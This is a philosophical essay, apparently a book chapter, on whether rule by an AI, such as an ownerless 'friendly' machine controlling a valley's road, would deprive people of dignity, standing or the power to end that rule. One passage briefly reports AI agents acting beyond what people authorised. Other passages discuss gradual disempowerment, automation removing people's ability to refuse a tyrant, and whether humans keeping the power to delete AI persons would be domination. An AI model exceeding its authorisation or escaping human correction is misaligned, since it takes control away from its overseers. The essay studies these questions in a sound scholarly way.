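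Birnbacher considers only civilians as possible victims, because soldiers take an active part in war and are therefore also subject to attack. Zając shares his scepticism but rejects this restriction. Even soldiers whom the enemy may lawfully kill have a right not to be killed by treachery or with unnecessary suffering, so they could in principle also have a right not to be killed by a machine.

Zając then reviews the arguments for such a right. Some people call a machine's choice of targets arbitrary. He replies that a process cannot be arbitrary if it reliably follows the law, so the objection is a doubt about whether the machine will follow it. He thinks only the argument about mercy is both valid and specifically about dignity, and he does not think it justifies a worldwide ban.

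Suppose soldiers face 1,000 lawful targets. They spare 20 out of mercy, but also kill 50 civilians through error or anger. Machines in their place would spare none of the targets and kill 10 civilians. The soldiers would kill 1,030 people and the machines 1,010, so if mercy matters because it saves lives, the machines do better. Heyns would answer that mercy also matters because it lets anyone facing the soldiers hope to be spared, even if that hope is usually in vain. Losing that hope is a real loss, but it is hard to believe that it outweighs the lives of 40 civilians.

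The argument also applies to more weapons than its supporters want. A soldier under an artillery bombardment cannot plead with a gunner ten miles away, and Heyns concedes that many targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* finds that supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity.

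Mercy is even less straightforward in a ruler than in an enemy. The mother who begs the autocrat to open the road has a hope that the mother facing a machine may lack. But he can grant her request only because he controls the road, and she depends on his mood. A republican can hardly credit him for such favours, since the power that lets him be merciful also makes her dependent on him. A machine's designers might also write an exception for parents of sick children into its rules. A mother who could cross whenever she met the conditions might well prefer that to relying on mercy.

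### Can anyone resent a machine?

The autocrat may show the mother mercy, and she can respond to him, for example by resenting his refusal. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings "reactive attitudes", meaning responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that other people show us. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. In the same way, we feel indignation on behalf of other people and guilt when the fault is our own.

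Strawson contrasted these attitudes with the "objective attitude", which we take when we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train, as a doctor might see a delusional patient. Someone who takes a wholly objective attitude to another person may fight him or even negotiate with him, but cannot really quarrel or reason with him.

This seems to be the only sensible attitude towards a machine without a mind. A man who kicks a broken lift usually feels foolish afterwards, because resentment includes a demand for some degree of goodwill, and a lift can't have any. If the AI in the second valley is as mindless as a lift, the mother can work around it, but resenting it makes no sense. Sparks and Jayaram allow that this would change if the AI had something like a will. She might then reasonably demand that it give her son's illness proper weight, and resent it if it did not.

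Even if the second mother cannot resent the machine, she can resent the people who built it or keep it running, and in most real cases there will be such people, as with Branford's lords. If the builders died long ago, she may have nobody living to hold responsible for her injury. People are in the same position after an earthquake, and few of them feel insulted by it. Still, she lacks one way of expressing self-respect. The first mother, by resenting the autocrat, insists that he owed her better. The second can tell her neighbours that she was owed better, but she cannot say it to whatever refused her.

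Strawson's distinction also supports a version of the dignity argument that does not depend on mercy or shame. A friendly superintelligence would probably predict what people were going to do and steer them away from harm. It would always treat them as Strawson's doctor treats the deluded patient. It might explain its decisions only to keep people calm. People could find this degrading even if they were healthy and safe, because the superintelligence would not treat them as people to reason with.

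This complaint is serious, but it applies to many human rulers too. Officials who design campaigns to make citizens eat less sugar often think about them in much the same way. But human officials can at least stop thinking this way. An official who meets one of these citizens at a party will argue with her, and he may change his mind about the sugar. Whether a machine could do the same depends on more than how it talks, because an AI system could easily produce the words of a good argument without caring whether it convinced people or just quietened them.

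### Contempt needs a mind

Strawson's example of the trodden hand also supports the opposite conclusion. If contempt makes an injury worse, and a machine cannot feel contempt, then a human master can harm people in a way that a machine cannot. A faulty turnstile that keeps someone out of a club spoils her evening, but a doorman who looks her up and down, laughs and lets only her friends in also humiliates her.

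Much of what people find most hateful about human domination is of this kind. Branford uses apartheid South Africa to explain why equality is about more than resources. Even if the government had given black people housing as good as white people's, segregation would have been wrong because it marked them as inferior. People held this view of them and organised a country around it. Zając makes a similar point about war. He thinks robots could hardly match human cruelty, because they cannot commit rape, most forms of torture, or deliberate acts of humiliation.

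Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that people may demean others without meaning to. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether an act demeans them depends on what it expresses in its social setting, not on what anyone intended. Reinhardt, in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this account to algorithms and supplements it with Kant's moral philosophy. Sending everyone with dark skin to a separate queue demeans them, even if the sorting is done by a scanner that has no opinion of them.

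This is right, but the queue demeans people because of how other people have treated them in a society with a history of segregation. In a town where people had always been equals, a scanner that sorted them by shoe size would be a nuisance, but nobody would feel humiliated. A machine can pass on human contempt very efficiently, but it has no contempt of its own.

Another reply is that counting for nothing is worse than being despised, because a master who hates his slave at least treats him as someone worth hating. There is some truth in this, since people sometimes find indifference harder to bear than anger. But it is hard to accept as a general claim about masters, because few people would choose to be ruled by someone who loathed them just because loathing is a form of attention.

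A human master may therefore recognise his subjects as persons or take pleasure in degrading them, while a mindless machine could do neither. Those who say machines do more harm to dignity tend to compare them with the conscientious judge and the merciful pilot, while those who say humans do more harm think of the slave owner. Replacing the best human rulers with a machine would deprive people of something valuable, but replacing the worst would spare them a great deal. The autocrat in the first valley is kind, so he compares well with the machine, but a town choosing a form of government for the next three centuries could not assume that all his successors would be kind.

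### Outrage at people and at algorithms

Experiments give some support to the view that people react to the mind behind an injury. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring, with more than 3,900 participants in Canada, Norway and the United States. Participants were less outraged by cases in which an algorithm had discriminated than by cases in which a person had.

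Bigman and colleagues explain this by people's belief that a machine lacks the motivation to be prejudiced. In another of the studies, which fits this explanation, participants were more outraged by a discriminating algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexist practices had created it. The algorithm treated the applicants the same way, but participants could more easily see somebody's prejudice behind it. Ignorance of the technology does not seem to explain the effect. In an experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, those who said they knew more about AI were still less outraged by the algorithm.

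The effect applies to credit as well as blame. Bigman and colleagues found that companies got less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. Strawson's account would predict this, because gratitude and resentment both respond to what someone intended.

Heyns predicted the opposite for war, that atrocities by algorithms would provoke a stronger outcry than the same atrocities by humans. He cited psychological experiments and the public reaction against autonomous weapons. Both could be correct, because hiring discrimination is much less serious than a massacre, and people may judge an act separately from the decision to let a machine perform it. Someone could consistently be furious with a general for sending a machine and feel no anger towards the machine. Bigman and colleagues themselves cite earlier research finding that people dislike letting machines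 make life-or-death decisions, partly because machines cannot feel emotions.

The experiments measure how people react when judging cases from the outside. They do not show how a rejected applicant feels, let alone how someone would feel after a lifetime under a machine. Dignity in Kant's sense does not depend on anyone's feelings, and Hellman's account also allows that a practice can demean people who have no complaint about it. Popular support for machine rule does not show that it respects people either. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI, and suggests that they may have been expressing distrust of one another.

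Attitudes bear more directly on dignity in the republican sense, the standing among persons that other people grant or refuse. Outrage is one way people grant it. When a crowd protests because an employer has turned women away, it tells everyone, including the women, that nobody may treat them like that. Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated, and they warn that this could weaken collective action against discrimination. A woman rejected by a sexist manager has probably suffered a greater insult than one screened out by a program. But she may also find it easier to get other people to take her side, even though both women lost the same job.

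## Can an AI system have a will, and can a person rank below it?

A woman rejected by a hiring program can still blame the employer who uses it. In the imaginary valley where a friendly AI closes the road, no person controls the AI, so the townspeople have a master only if the AI can be one. For republicans, that depends largely on whether it has a will. People who dread becoming an AI's pets usually also fear that it would rank above them. This is a separate worry, because an AI might have a will and still not be something a person can rank below.

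### Five dimensions of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that agency varies along five dimensions, so one being may have more agency than another in some respects and less in others.

The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many different situations and tries to restore them when something disturbs them. Even bacteria are slightly goal-directed, since they avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator isn't, because attributing goals to it doesn't help explain what it does. Autonomy is the ability to start acting without anyone intervening and, at higher levels, to learn enough from experience to acquire goals that no designer put there, as cats do. Efficacy is the ability to change the world without anyone else's help. Planning means making decisions that depend on one another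 over time, which requires having learned that some things are worth getting only as means to something later. The most demanding dimension is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and he leaves open whether there are simpler ways to qualify.

A speed camera is no more goal-directed than the calculator. It measures a car's speed, compares it with the limit and takes a photograph, but it isn't trying to bring about any particular state of the traffic. If someone covers the lens, the camera doesn't try to uncover it. Dung treats some goal-directedness as a condition for all the other dimensions, so the camera is not an agent at all.

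AI agents in 2026 are language models that can also run programs, search the web and send messages while working through a task of many steps. They therefore don't match Dung's example of a system without autonomy or efficacy, which was a language model that only answered prompts with text. A person usually still gives the agent its task, but the agent then works by itself and tries another approach when one fails. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that some of their agents had acted beyond what people had authorised. Such behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning goals, but so is a dog's behaviour. It is much less certain whether these agents act for reasons in Dung's full sense, since a system can produce a plausible account of its reasons that has little to do with what caused its behaviour.

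The ruler of the second valley would score highly on every dimension, because it pursues the town's safety year after year, plans ahead, operates the barrier without human help, and can change its mind when someone gives it a good argument. Not every superintelligence would score this way, since an extremely clever system might only answer questions.

A score for agency does not measure power over people, though. Dung says that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, lacks efficacy. A paralysed dictator whose soldiers obeyed his eye movements would also lack efficacy, but he could still dominate a country. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so a machine that only gave advice might also dominate people who relied on it for everything. Keeping an AI system away from robots and weapons would therefore not be enough to prevent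 it from dominating people.

### Corporations, thermostats and Martin Luther

People have lived for centuries with powerful agents that aren't human beings, such as corporations, courts and states. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with them. He defines an intentional agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent that pursues profit, and List thinks that if they cannot do without this assumption, they have a provisional reason to believe it is true. We can explain a volcano without assuming it is an agent. If offices and procedures can make something an agent, there seems to be no reason in principle why electronics could not. List also describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence,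 with people as the hardware.

List illustrates the comparison with a disaster that Pettit has also discussed. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the legal proceedings found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List concludes that in such cases people should hold the company itself responsible, as well as any guilty staff. He thinks the same could one day be true of AI systems, if they can make moral judgements and respond to them.

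AI systems differ from companies in a way that matters for domination. A company acts only when some of its members act, whereas an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. List compares the system's designers with parents, who do much to shape a child but are not normally responsible for what the adult child does. Someone with a complaint against a company can at least look for people inside it who could behave differently, but an ownerless AI has no such people.

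A later paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024), sets out what a system needs in order to have a will of its own. It must be an intentional agent, it must have alternatives to choose between, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to what it does. List's test for these conditions is whether treating the system as making choices explains its behaviour better. A thermostat and a chess computer both fail this test, because a simpler description without choices explains their behaviour equally well.

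The test also helps with the AI in the second valley, which might "think" winter travel is dangerous only in the sense that a thermostat "wants" a room to be warm. If the townspeople could predict the barrier's position from a snow gauge, the comparison with a thermostat would be right. But if they could predict it only by considering what the machine believed about avalanches and how much it cared about a sick child on the other side, they would need the language of belief and choice, and List would say that the machine probably has a will.

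List also answers the difficulty with Lazar's test for power. The test requires that a system could have done otherwise, but each step in a program may determine the next. List argues that alternatives can still exist at the level of beliefs and goals, just as a person can have a real choice even if physics fixes what each of her neurons does. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly told his judges that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to give up his values.

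A perfectly friendly AI might be in Luther's position. Everyone could predict that it would never close the road out of spite, but closing it would still be one of its options. If so, giving a machine unshakeably good motives would not make it *unable* to act against people. Sparrow concedes that people would be free under a machine with such an inability, but very few machines would then qualify.

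List says that a system may count as having a will if it is too complex for anyone to explain in other terms. This seems to make having a will depend on how clever the observers are. If an engineer found a simple mechanical explanation of the AI, it would apparently lose its will. List can reply that the success of an explanation is only evidence about whether a system has a will, so the engineer would have discovered that the AI never had one. That reply is reasonable, but it means that the townspeople could be wrong for generations about whether they had a master.

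### Does a master have to be conscious?

Neither Dung nor List makes consciousness part of agency. List thinks a being could in principle choose and control its actions without experiencing anything, and that another could have experiences without controlling anything. Dung agrees the two ideas are separate, but leaves open whether some kinds of agency can in fact occur only in conscious beings.

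Pettit holds that a dominating party must be aware of its power, because nobody can use an unknown power at will. This reason supports a weak reading of "aware", on which a being needs only to have the information and be able to use it, not to have a certain experience. An unconscious machine that keeps track of its control over the road, and takes this into account in its decisions, is aware in this sense. Pettit also defines an agent as a system that can reliably bring about certain effects in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. This definition does not mention experience, and he applies it to states and companies.

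One could object that states and companies, unlike machines, have conscious members. Pettit's example of domination by an informal group is a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a customer if each knows that the others would back him up in telling the customer to leave. Only the individual people in this example are aware of anything, and a machine has no members whose awareness it could share. List considers a similar objection about morality, that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its employees can. He answers that what matters is what the company can do, however it does it. The same answer seems right for domination, because the townspeople depend on how the AI can use its knowledge of the road, and it could use that knowledge in the same ways whether or not it felt anything.

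Even on the weaker meaning, the awareness condition rules some things out. Suppose a bear settles on the only path out of a village. By List's standards the bear is probably an agent that makes choices, and it can stop anyone from leaving, but few people would call the villagers its subjects. This is probably because the bear doesn't know that anyone is choosing whether to leave, and so doesn't know it has power over that choice. An AI system that can predict what a woman will want, and which message would change her mind, is much better equipped than the bear to dominate her.

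The condition also has the strange result that engineers could prevent domination, strictly speaking, by keeping a machine ignorant of its own abilities. Suppose an AI system runs a town's water supply and could cut off any house, but its model of the town does not include this fact. On Pettit's account, the AI does not yet dominate anyone. He distinguishes between a power that an agent already has and the possibility that it will gain one. An existing power is a reason for complaint however unlikely the agent is to use it, whereas a possible power is worrying only to the extent that the agent is likely to gain it. But Pettit accepts that hidden powers are likely to come to light, and the residents would be unwise to count on a machine that learns to remain ignorant.

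### Standing below another person

Even if the AI has a will and dominates the townspeople, they do not necessarily rank below it. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that a concern to avoid relations of inferiority drives political thinking far more than philosophers recognise. He thinks freedom and fair shares alone cannot explain why people value democracy and the rule of law, or why they object to paternalism and corruption.

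Pettit describes how, on this theory, one person, Loman, might come to rank below another, Hyman. Hyman may have power over Loman, more power than Loman over other people, or more of other people's regard without having earned it. The difference must also affect how they behave or feel. It does if Hyman uses his power or welcomes it, for example by accepting gifts from people who want to placate him. It also does if Loman fears Hyman or is grateful for his restraint. Such inequalities are less objectionable when something tempers them, for example when they are brief, affect only one part of life or are easy to escape. Bondage and caste are the extreme cases because nothing tempers them.

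The kind autocrat in the first valley clearly ranks above his subjects. He uses his power every November, they are grateful for his kindness, and they cannot easily escape him.

Kolodny holds that only individual natural persons can be one another's superiors or inferiors. Pettit quotes him as calling it "a kind of category mistake" to rank an individual below a collective body. A woman may be at the mercy of her bank, but the bank is not her social superior as a duke might be. Kolodny's *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), which replies to three critics, repeats the restriction to natural individuals and calls it plausible in itself.

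Kolodny makes the point about collectives, so applying it to machines is an inference. Taken literally, his restriction means that nobody could rank below an AI system, however powerful, because it is not a natural person. The people of the second valley would have a ruler that was not their superior. Minsky's pets would depend completely on the machines that kept them, but they would not be inferior to those machines in Loman's sense.

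The reasons for the restriction fit companies better than machines, which weakens the inference. Kolodny thinks that ranking requires a genuine relationship in which one party is identifiably higher than the other. A woman's neighbours would not compare her with a bank as they might with another member of the community, but a single AI that talked to her every day, remembered her childhood and gave her permission to travel might well seem to be such a member. Kolodny also traces people's dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals, which symbols and self-consciousness have since transformed. Machines had no part in that history, but people could still bow to one. If he is right to restrict ranking to natural persons, someone who bowed to a machine would be wrong to treat it as a superior, just as they would be if they bowed to a mountain.

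### Alien power

On Kolodny's theory, people under a machine's power could still have a complaint. He recognises a separate problem, which he calls being subject to alien power. This power can be natural or artificial, and it can belong to a superior, an equal or neither. A machine that closes the road easily fits this description. Kolodny accepts that alien power may be objectionable, but he thinks inferiority to another person is more obviously so.

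According to Kolodny, a state cannot be anyone's superior, but citizens can rank below the people who make it up, because the state is also, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". He doubts that anything could stop the state's power from being alien. For that, each citizen would somehow have to be the author of its commands. He is more hopeful about inferiority, because officials may stop being superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, obey the same laws as everyone else and answer to the citizens, and if citizens have an equal opportunity to influence them.

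An ownerless AI would avoid the problem of inferiority without any of these arrangements, because no other people would be ruling through it. If the only objection to government were that it sets some people above others, this machine would be preferable to almost every government in history, which is hard to believe. Most people who disliked the idea of living in the second valley would not change their minds on learning that the ruler was not technically their superior, which suggests that the complaint about alien power is more serious than Kolodny allows.

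Pettit argues for a similar conclusion about human masters in his paper for a September 2026 colloquium at New York University. Kolodny claims that words such as "mastery" and "servitude" refer to inferiority. Pettit answers that they refer to power, and that people under a despot will complain first about being at his mercy and only then about ranking below him. He quotes Jake Zuehl's observation that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", so both theories can explain it. Kolodny also accuses republicans of worrying about what happens only in imaginary worlds. Pettit replies that someone's power to interfere is a fact about the actual world, even if they never use it.

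Pettit's best example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under law and custom. If inferiority were her only problem, Pettit argues, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of goodwill and perhaps to regret his power. But to end the domination, somebody would have to change the law. He adds that a weaker party could also end her subordination by being defiant, and would have only herself to blame if she stayed submissive.

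Pettit goes too far here, even on his own summary of Kolodny. Any one of the reactions he lists is enough to make someone subordinate, so Loman remains subordinate despite his defiance while Hyman is still giving him orders. Nora would likewise be subordinate to Torvald, despite his goodwill, if she felt indebted to him for it. If a machine could be a superior at all, people's gratitude to a friendly machine ruler would help to place them below it, and the better it treated them, the more grateful they would probably be.

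### Inferiority without a superior

Elena Icardi, one of the critics Kolodny replies to, argues that his theory leaves out some objectionable inequalities of power because it requires a superior individual. She thinks Gädeke's idea of systemic domination, which requires no particular dominator, accounts for them better. If Icardi is right, a society under a machine might be another case that Kolodny's theory leaves out.

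Kolodny replies that Gädeke is really describing social hierarchy. He imagines a society without taxis where drivers sometimes give people lifts but, because of prejudice, nobody stops for black hitchhikers. A driver who passes a hitchhiker does not interfere with his choice. White people still have more power than black people in this society, and Kolodny's theory already covers this kind of comparative power. He thinks white people might be a dominant group there, but that it would be odd to say they dominate, because some of them may have no power to affect a black person at all.

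Kolodny also thinks his theory covers inequalities that Gädeke's does not. In one of his examples, the law sets harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people, but both punishments deter attackers equally well. Neither group has more power as a result, yet the law gives them unequal regard. If an automated court applied this law with perfect accuracy, black citizens would still be inferior to white citizens, whether or not anyone could be inferior to the court.

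This exchange also helps classify an ownerless AI that treats everyone alike, which was hard to do on Gädeke's account. Kolodny points out that Gädeke cannot mean that people suffer systemic domination whenever they live under norms they do not control. Everybody would then suffer it, and she denies that the men in her example do. On his reading, systemic domination requires that some people have more power than others, so an AI whose rules constrained everyone equally and gave nobody an advantage would not produce it. Republicans could still object to the machine's own power over people, but they would need Pettit's theory rather than Gädeke's.

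### If the AI is a person

If an AI were itself a person, it would be much harder to say that nobody can rank below it. The AI would have to be a person in the moral sense, with standing for its own sake. Legal personhood would not be enough. Companies already have it, and List describes a 2017 report in which the European Parliament proposed exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for damage they caused. List thinks a conscious AI might have a claim to moral standing, though he calls the possibility very hypothetical. Dung, who does not take a side, reports that several philosophers think agency without consciousness might suffice, perhaps in a being that can reflect on its own interests and endorse them.

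Suppose the AI in the second valley is a person in this sense: it has experiences, cares how its life goes, and takes part in the town's affairs as one individual among others. It would still not be a *natural* person, but "natural" would now describe only how it came into existence, and it is hard to see why its origin should decide whether it can look down on anybody. The townspeople would probably rank below it just as the people of the first valley rank below the autocrat.

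The complaint about rank therefore becomes stronger as a machine becomes more like a person, while some of the complaints about dignity become weaker. Susienka objects that a program cannot recognise the people it judges, and Heyns that an autonomous weapon cannot show mercy. A machine that was a person might do both, and a mother could sensibly resent it if it refused. Critics of machine rule cannot make both kinds of complaint in full about the same machine. The townspeople may be unable to find out whether their ruler is a person, and so may not know which complaint they are entitled to make.

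Suppose that 50 AI persons govern a town of 5,000 human beings by majority vote. None of them is anybody's master, because each needs at least 25 others to agree. Kolodny's account of caste fits this town well. A member of a lower caste may have no individual master, but each member of the higher caste counts as his superior. Dividing power among the AI persons could prevent any one of them from dominating the town and still leave every human being below all 50.

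Human beings would also have duties to such a ruler. If people kept the power to delete or rewrite an AI person whenever they liked, they would dominate it on Pettit's definition, as masters dominate slaves. A republican would then have to find an arrangement in which people and the AI could each check the other, rather than put people firmly in charge.

### One ruler over everyone

If the AI is instead not a person and stands in the same relation to every human being, people might at least be equal among themselves. A machine might be better than any government has been at preventing what Pettit calls horizontal domination, in which citizens dominate one another. It could stop employers from bullying their staff and husbands from controlling their wives. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people whether or not they know about them. Citizens could look one another in the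 eye and would have no officials to defer to.

This equality could easily break down. Suppose the AI grants 60% of requests from most townspeople, but 90% from one family that has learned how to phrase them. Neighbours would soon bring their requests to the family and offer favours in return. The family would have more power than anyone else, even though the AI had no affection for it. To keep people equal, the AI would have to give everyone the same influence over its decisions, and the easiest way to do this would be to give nobody any influence.

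Kolodny's principle of equal influence requires that each person under a superior power have as much opportunity as anyone else to influence how it is used. The principle seems to allow a power that nobody can influence, since no individual then has more influence than another. His theory would therefore find little inferiority among people who were equally powerless.

Republicans ask for equality, but they also think each person must have enough protection. Pettit describes three powers that a people must take from the state if it is not to dominate them. A state has corralling power if it can keep people within its borders against their will, discriminatory power if it can treat like cases differently, and discretionary power if it can choose the laws regardless of what the citizens think. The AI in the second valley uses its corralling power every winter. Its builders might have removed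 its discriminatory power by making it apply the same rules to everyone, but it would still have discretionary power, since it could choose any uniform rules it liked. Pettit quotes Cicero's remark that liberty is not liberty at all unless it is equal throughout. The townspeople would meet that condition, because the rich and the poor would be equally unable to open the road.

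## Could a machine's rule ever be ended?

The people of the first valley cannot open the road in winter either, but their ruler will die. If he is sixty and lives to eighty, a girl born this year will be twenty when the town gets a chance to do without him. The AI system in the second valley does not age, so nobody there can hope to outlive it. Many people would call this the worst thing about a machine ruler. It might rule for ever without needing anyone, whereas human tyrants die, quarrel with their friends and need thousands of others to obey them.

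Death is the least reliable of these limits on tyrants, because an heir can take over. The need for obedience matters more, because it constrains every tyrant throughout his rule.

### What a tyrant borrows from his subjects

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written as a young man in about 1550, the French lawyer Étienne de La Boétie asks why a million people put up with one man who is often weaker and more cowardly than they are. He argues that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that his subjects lend him the others he uses to spy on people and beat them. La Boétie concludes that people can end a tyrant's rule by refusing to serve him, without attacking him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he tells them, and he says the tyrant will then fall like a statue that has lost its pedestal.

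David Hume reached a similar conclusion in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). The governed always have force on their side, so a ruler has only opinion to support him. By opinion, Hume mainly means people's belief that the government benefits them and that the ruler has a right to his power. Fear alone cannot keep a ruler in power. A tyrant can overpower only a few people himself, so people fear him only because they expect others to carry out his orders. Hume accepts that a Roman emperor could drive his harmless subjects like animals, against their will, but argues that he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

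Hume's version is more realistic. A farmer who stops obeying by himself goes to prison, so it matters much more whether the people with weapons keep obeying. La Boétie writes as if a whole nation could make up its mind at once, but he comes closer to Hume when he describes how a tyranny works from day to day. Five or six people influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under those six, six thousand hold offices under the six hundred, and millions have some small stake in the regime. The favourites at the top know that a man who can do anything might turn on them next. La Boétie thinks this is why most tyrants of earlier times were killed by the people closest to them.

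Hume and La Boétie show only that somebody could always end a tyranny, not that tyrannies are likely to fall. Hume thought people become attached to any government that is old enough, and La Boétie thought people born under a tyrant see their condition as natural.

### A hundred posts

An invented example shows how machines could change this. A ruler's government stops working unless at least 60 of its 100 posts are filled. If humans hold all 100, 41 refusals leave only 59 filled and end his rule. Suppose he starts replacing his officials with machines that never refuse an order.

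| Posts filled by machines | Posts filled by people | Refusals needed to end the rule | Share of the human officials who must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 20 | 80 | 41 | 51% |
| 40 | 60 | 41 | 68% |
| 59 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | Impossible | – |
| 80 | 20 | Impossible | – |

Ending the rule always takes 41 refusals, but fewer people can refuse as machines replace officials. With 59 machines in place, a single loyal official is enough to save the ruler. Once the ruler installs a sixtieth machine, the remaining officials cannot remove him even if they all refuse. With 80 machines, all 20 remaining officials can walk out and he still has 20 more posts filled than he needs.

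The sixtieth machine might run the land registry, and it need not look any different from the fifty-ninth. People who watched the change year by year could easily miss the moment they lost the power to stop it, particularly if they had never used that power.

The example treats all posts as equally important, which they never are. If the 80 machines need five technicians to keep them running, those five alone can end the rule by refusing to work. Automation would then have left fewer people with that power but not abolished it, at least until machines could also do the technicians' work.

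A recent dispute in the United States fits this pattern. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* (2026), Ball, a former White House adviser, explains that the AI company Anthropic had a contract to supply its model Claude to the American military. The contract restricted the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human intervention. When officials tried to renegotiate, Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. The government cancelled the contract and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally applies to firms such as Huawei, and Anthropic sued. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the official in charge, complaining that "we are dependent on this one provider".

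A government that relies less on the consciences of its soldiers may, for a while, rely more on the consciences of its suppliers. Suppliers are a weaker check, because a government can punish a company or switch to a more compliant one much more easily than it can replace an army. Citizens also do not choose the company's directors, so a republican would see the directors' veto as one more power that the public does not control.

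### When institutions stop needing people

The argument does not require a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to seize power and no human planned it.

The argument starts from the fact that governments and economies mostly give people roughly what they want. This is partly because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need them. A state that needs taxes, soldiers and competent clerks has reason to educate its population and keep its goodwill. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they sometimes refuse orders. In the American economy, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and businesses have reason to serve workers as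 customers because workers have wages to spend.

If AI systems did nearly all this work better and more cheaply, institutions would no longer need people. People's deliberate influence would also weaken, since a strike has no force when nobody needs the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers have less reason to listen to citizens because they depend less on taxpayers. Competition would make the change hard to refuse, because a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. Governments might step in, but the companies that profited from automation would use their wealth to influence them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be "effectively irreversible".

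In the milder of the paper's two outcomes, people may be richer than ever, perhaps because the state pays them an income, but they no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Life in the second valley looks like the milder outcome, because its people are warm and well fed but nothing that happens there depends on their cooperation.

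Critics can attack this argument at several points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines gradual scenarios of this kind, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil also shows only a tendency. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, although it had been one beforehand and still needed its people to work. Institutions also sometimes look after people they don't need. For example, most states pay pensions to people who will never work again. But pensioners can vote, and younger people expect to need a pension themselves, so it is hard to say how much of this is kindness.

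The last of these objections matters most for a friendly AI, which by definition would look after people without needing them. Kulveit and colleagues show that people ruled by such a machine would have lost a protection that nearly everyone has had until now, though they do not show that the machine is impossible. Even a cruel autocrat has to keep his soldiers and officials fed and willing to serve him, but people under the machine would have only its good character to protect them.

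### The silent consensus

Dean Ball, who now heads a team at OpenAI that studies the future of institutions, thinks that many people in the AI industry privately expect something like the second valley. He calls this the silent consensus. In his 2026 Harvard lecture, which OpenAI published as his own view under the title *The Silent Consensus*, he asks the audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money. If human managers only slow the company down, they have every reason to hand over control. When this happens throughout the economy, and then in government, human beings lose what Ball calls their primacy.

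Each decision to delegate can make sense by itself, and no machine has to rebel or owner wish anyone harm for people to lose control. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball compares people in the happy version of this future to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. Not everyone who shares the silent consensus welcomes this, but none of them can think of an alternative that would survive the arrival of superintelligent machines.

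Ball says he despises this future. He calls himself a human chauvinist and appeals to the civilisation that human beings have built, but he also has an argument that does not rely on pride in the species. A citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, so he sees no reason why she should lose it when a more intelligent machine arrives. The argument is right about standing, but it does little to show that she could keep her power. Ball admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside machines far cleverer than themselves.

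*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, an article in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, criticises the remedies in the lecture. It says Ball was willing to confine knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalise the industry, and objects that this would save people from rule by machines by handing them over to a human monopoly. The account is hostile, and Ball warns elsewhere against concentrating power too much. But the danger it describes is real, because anyone strong enough to keep superintelligent machines out of everybody else's hands would be well placed to use them.

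### An autocrat with machine guards

A human autocrat with obedient machines in 80 of the hundred posts would be just as free of his subjects as a superintelligence with the same 80, because that freedom depends on who fills the posts. In *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), Ball quotes Hume's remark that rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, then adds, "But perhaps no longer." A state might soon use force without soldiers, raise its revenue from data centres, and automate most of its bureaucracy.

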